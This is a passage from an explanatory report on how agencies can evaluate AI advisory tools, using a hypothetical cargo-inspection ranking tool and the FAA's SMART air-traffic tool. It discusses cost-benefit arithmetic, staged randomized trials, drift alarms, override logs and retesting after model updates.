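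Planners can compare damage from past floods in towns that had a similar project with damage in towns that did not. If the tool attaches probabilities to its forecasts, planners can check them against what happened. For example, about 16 of 20 events given an 80% chance should happen. Planners can also change uncertain inputs and see which projects stay in the recommended package.

These are all proxy measures. A town might adopt a building rule and never enforce it, and the tool may recommend the same package under many assumptions because they all share an error. Without strong evidence from past disasters, planners should usually choose their own package first and use the tool as a second opinion. If an agency wants to follow the tool's budget, it can release part of the money, check the first predictions, and then decide on the rest. This works for an advice programme but not for a flood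 wall, which protects nobody until it is finished.

### When one more threat a week isn't worth it

Cargo inspections give faster results, but a gain in a trial can still disappear once the agency counts the staff time the tool takes and the weapons it misses. Suppose the officers' list leads to three finds a week and the tool's list leads to four, from the same 200 inspections. Staff spend 60 hours a week correcting the tool's data, checking its output and dealing with faults. The tool also misses weapons in shipments from long-trusted importers, which officers now catch about once every five weeks (0.2 a week) through tips from dock workers.

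If an inspection takes four staff-hours and the agency can't hire anyone, the tool costs it 15 inspections a week. At the tool's average rate, the other 185 find 4 × 185 / 200 = 3.7 threats. The gain has fallen from 1 to 0.7. (The loss would be smaller if the 15 shipments at the bottom of the list were less likely than average to contain threats.)

The total of 3.7 already reflects the missed weapons, since the tool finds none of them. But a simple count treats all threats as equally harmful. Suppose a weapon from a trusted importer does w times as much harm as any other threat. Measured in ordinary threats, the weekly gain is

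gain = 3.7 − (2.8 + 0.2w) = 0.9 − 0.2w

When w is 1, the gain is 0.7. When w is 4.5, it is zero. Other changes can also remove the gain:

| What changes, with the rest held constant | Starting value | The gain vanishes at |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent on the tool | 60 hours a week | 200 hours a week |
| Harm from a missed kind of weapon, relative to others | 1 | 4.5 |
| Share of other threats that smugglers move to trusted importers | 0% | About 19% |
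| Extra finds from the same 200 inspections | 1 a week | About 0.24 a week |

The third row is the most worrying for the agency, because smugglers need to move less than a fifth of their other threats to cancel the benefit. The last row shows why uncertainty in the trial results matters. If a trial with 55 weeks in each group measured a gain of one, the result would be consistent with a true gain of only 0.3. After allowing for staff time, that would leave about one extra find every 19 weeks.

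The agency may be able to use both the tool and the tips. Suppose officers keep 10 of the 185 inspections for tips and still find 0.2 threats a week from them. The other 175, chosen by the tool, find 3.5, so the total is again 3.7, and smugglers can no longer rely on trusted importers to avoid inspection. A supervisor can make this change if the tool's ranking is a default, but she might have to wait for next year's budget if the allocation is fixed.

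### The cost of waiting

Delay is also risky. The cargo agency's officers miss seven of the 10 threats each week, and smugglers can use AI without waiting for a trial. An agency isn't being cautious if it demands perfect evidence for a new tool but accepts an old method whose performance it has never measured.

Limited use can reduce the cost of waiting while producing evidence. Suppose silent running leaves the agency thinking there is a 60% chance that the tool adds one find a week and a 40% chance that it loses one. Ignoring staff time, its options over two years are:

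| Choice | Expected extra finds in two years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the tool now and never check it | 21 |
| Study it for a year without using it, then make the right decision | 31 |
| Use it in half of the first 26 weeks, then keep it only if it is ahead | 44 |

The 26-week trial is too short to be reliable by normal research standards. After it, the agency would reject a good tool about 9% of the time and keep a bad one about 5% of the time, and the figure of 44 accounts for those errors. The trial is still better than the alternatives because the agency gets some benefit while it runs and then usually makes the right choice.

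Immediate adoption makes more sense when the earlier evidence is stronger. If the agency were 90% sure that the tool was good, adopting it at once would produce 83 extra finds on average, compared with 74 from the limited trial. But a vendor's benchmark score isn't enough to justify that much confidence; the agency would need something like consistent results from random inspections and tests with dummy weapons.

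The agency also has to keep its use of the tool limited during the trial. If it closes its old targeting unit after a month, it has in practice adopted the tool, regardless of the trial's results.

### A limited launch in air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, introduced Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) in "a limited mode" around Washington on 21 September 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, not DHS, but its tool also advises staff on where to act first. SMART predicts congestion by combining about 200 streams of data on such things as weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

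On paper, SMART only advises the people who decide whether to change a route. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act.

Airlines had used this kind of advice before. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines said it took a while to convince dispatchers that the software was "a decision-making aid". Sceptics questioned whether a tool that helped airline dispatchers could work for the whole national airspace.

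The FAA planned a 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, it announced it was expanding SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which manage traffic between airports. According to the FAA's early results, reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), SMART had contributed to new routes for 180 flights, with an average saving of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

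That adds up to 30 hours of flight time saved from fewer than four reroutes a day. The savings can only be estimated, because nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route. An average for rerouted flights also doesn't show whether the changes delayed other aircraft, or how many of the reroutes staff would have made without SMART.

The launch was a good opportunity for a stronger test, because delays are common and the results arrive within hours. The FAA could have randomly chosen the days on which specialists forwarded SMART's recommendations, then compared total delays at the three Washington-area airports on days with and without them. Randomizing whole days would have been better than randomizing single flights, since moving one aircraft changes the congestion that others face. Fifty days would have provided about 25 of each kind. Weather might have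 hidden a small effect, though the FAA could have reduced that problem by pairing days with similar forecasts.

In an October letter, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked what measures would determine whether the 90-day evaluation succeeded and who would conduct it. They also asked how staff recorded accepted and rejected recommendations, and how SMART performed with degraded data or during an outage. The November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. The FAA may have good answers, but it expanded the tool without publishing them.

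### Checks after adoption

An agency can't assume a tool will keep performing as well as it did in the trial. It therefore needs to compare the tool regularly with the old method and run faster checks that can reveal a sudden fault.

#### A continuing random comparison and fallback drills

The cargo agency could pick one week in every eight at random and use the officers' own list that week. If the tool really adds 0.7 finds a week, the agency would miss four or five finds a year by doing this. Six or seven weeks a year are too few to measure a small change, but the results accumulate over the years. The agency should also continue its random inspections of low-ranked cargo.

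The weeks without the tool also keep officers in practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that short studies can't show whether workers come to depend on AI in ways that leave them less capable when they lose access. Officers who have started from the tool's list for three years may no longer know how to build their own.

The agency should also run an unannounced drill to find out, before a real outage, whether officers can work without the tool. For example, a manager could switch it off at seven on a Monday morning and record how long officers take to produce a usable list. If they can't finish before inspectors start work at eight, the agency needs a simpler backup, such as the old scoring rules.

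#### Drift alarms

A drift alarm warns staff when the tool's inputs, output or results move outside their usual range. The agency could set alarms for blank fields, late notices, the number of flags and the number of finds. DHS has a basic version for its tool that detects personal information in cyber-threat reports. According to GAO, analysts check a dashboard each month for the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time from detection to sharing.

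Input alarms can detect a broken data feed within hours, but a fall in finds takes longer to detect. At 3.7 finds a week, the cargo agency would expect about 30 in eight weeks of using the tool. If it sets an alarm for 19 or fewer, and finds vary only by chance, the alarm will go off by mistake about once every six years. If the tool's finds fall by half, the alarm has an 89% chance of going off at the end of the first eight weeks. By then inspectors will have missed about 15 threats they would previously have found.

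The alarm doesn't explain the fall, which could also mean that the tool has deterred smugglers. Testing the tool with a new set of dummy weapons would help the agency find the cause, especially if the test imitates new smuggling methods.

#### Override logs

The agency should continue the override log from the trial. It also needs to open a random sample of the shipments the supervisor removed, or it won't learn whether her changes helped.

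If the supervisor overrode 20% of the tool's choices in the first month and 2% a year later, the tool may have improved, or she may have stopped checking. Testers can find out by occasionally adding a shipment that plainly doesn't belong on the list, such as a container that inspectors opened the day before. If she leaves it there, the low override rate isn't evidence that the ranking is good.

### What to retest after a change

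A new model, a new data source and a new mission call for different tests:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version, same data and mission | Replay recent notices on both versions, run the new one silently, and inspect samples where their lists differ |
| New data feed or declaration form | Check for blank, late or differently coded fields, then repeat the silent run |
| New screen or instructions to staff | Repeat the exercise with officers, even if the scores have not changed |
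| New mission, such as air parcels instead of sea cargo | Measure a new baseline and begin the tests again |

Even a routine model update can change a large part of the list. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer models that predict a patient's risk of breast cancer, heart problems or sepsis. When both models had the same prediction target, between 47% and 65% of the patients in the newer model's top 5% were also in the older model's. When the targets differed, the overlap was 2.5% in one comparison and 14% in another. The overlap was also smaller for smaller top groups. The cargo agency inspects only the top 2%, so an update could easily replace half of its list.

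The researchers suggest using this overlap to make the next trial smaller. Investigators would reuse the earlier trial's results for patients both models rate as high-risk, and recruit mainly patients only the new model rates as high-risk. In simulated breast-screening studies, this reduced the number of new participants by 46.6% while maintaining an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Reuse is valid only if the two trials match in their kinds of patient, outcome measure and treatment, and clinicians follow the advice to a similar extent in both. Security agencies will find these conditions harder to meet than hospitals will, because smugglers change their methods in response to inspections. The cargo agency might reuse results from the last three months but should be wary of results from two years ago.

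The agency also has to examine what the update removes. Suppose the old and new versions each select 200 shipments, and 100 of these are the same. Inspecting only the 100 newly selected shipments would show which threats the update catches, but any threats it misses that the old version caught would be among the 100 it dropped. Inspectors should open random samples from both groups.

### If the model changes before the trial ends

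Many AI models will receive several updates during a two-year trial, so the agency may end up with results for a version that nobody uses any more. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, call this "intervention drift". They propose a series of short randomised trials. The first provides preliminary evidence, and later ones test whether the finding recurs with new versions and in new settings. Researchers combine the results as they accumulate.

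Harrison and colleagues' own example is a four-week trial of an AI science tutor in English secondary schools. Students with the tutor scored higher than students who revised in their usual way, with an effect size of 0.33, which is between small and medium. But 31% of the 929 students who took the first test did not take the last one, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the tutor group, so Harrison and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

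The cargo agency would learn much less from a four-week trial than a school would, because every student produces a score. With the tool on for two weeks and off for two, the agency might record eight finds with it and six without, and a useless tool would do at least that well by luck about a third of the time. Short trials could still measure things that occur often, such as staff hours, overrides and delays to lawful cargo. To measure the tool's effect on finding threats, the agency would have to combine many trials.

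It could do that by continuing the weekly lottery through each update and recording which version was in use. The result would describe the tool as the vendor updates it. That may be the most useful result for an agency buying a service rather than a model that never changes, although a good average could hide a bad version. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a more formal approach called an adaptive platform trial, in which researchers add new model versions and retire old ones following rules they set in advance.

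Some medical systems might change continuously, with no clear versions to compare. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes monitoring and validating such systems while they learn from new data and from their users. Separate versions would be safer for a cargo tool. If the tool kept learning from inspection results, the agency would struggle to trace a missed weapon to a particular change, and smugglers could try to influence what the tool learned.

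The agency can also set limits on updates before they arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration uses this idea for medical devices in its predetermined change control plans. The cargo agency's plan might allow a new version after a four-week silent run if the data and mission are the same, at least 150 of its top 200 shipments are also in the old version's top 200, and it ranks dummy weapons at least as high as the old version did. Any other update would need a new comparison in live work.

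Some findings will still apply after the vendor updates the model. If a trial shows that rankings arrive too late on Mondays or that inspectors can't reach containers before they leave port, a more accurate version won't solve the problem. But the agency can interpret its other results only if it knows when the model changed. Its contract should require the vendor to announce every update and keep the old version available until the agency has finished its checks.
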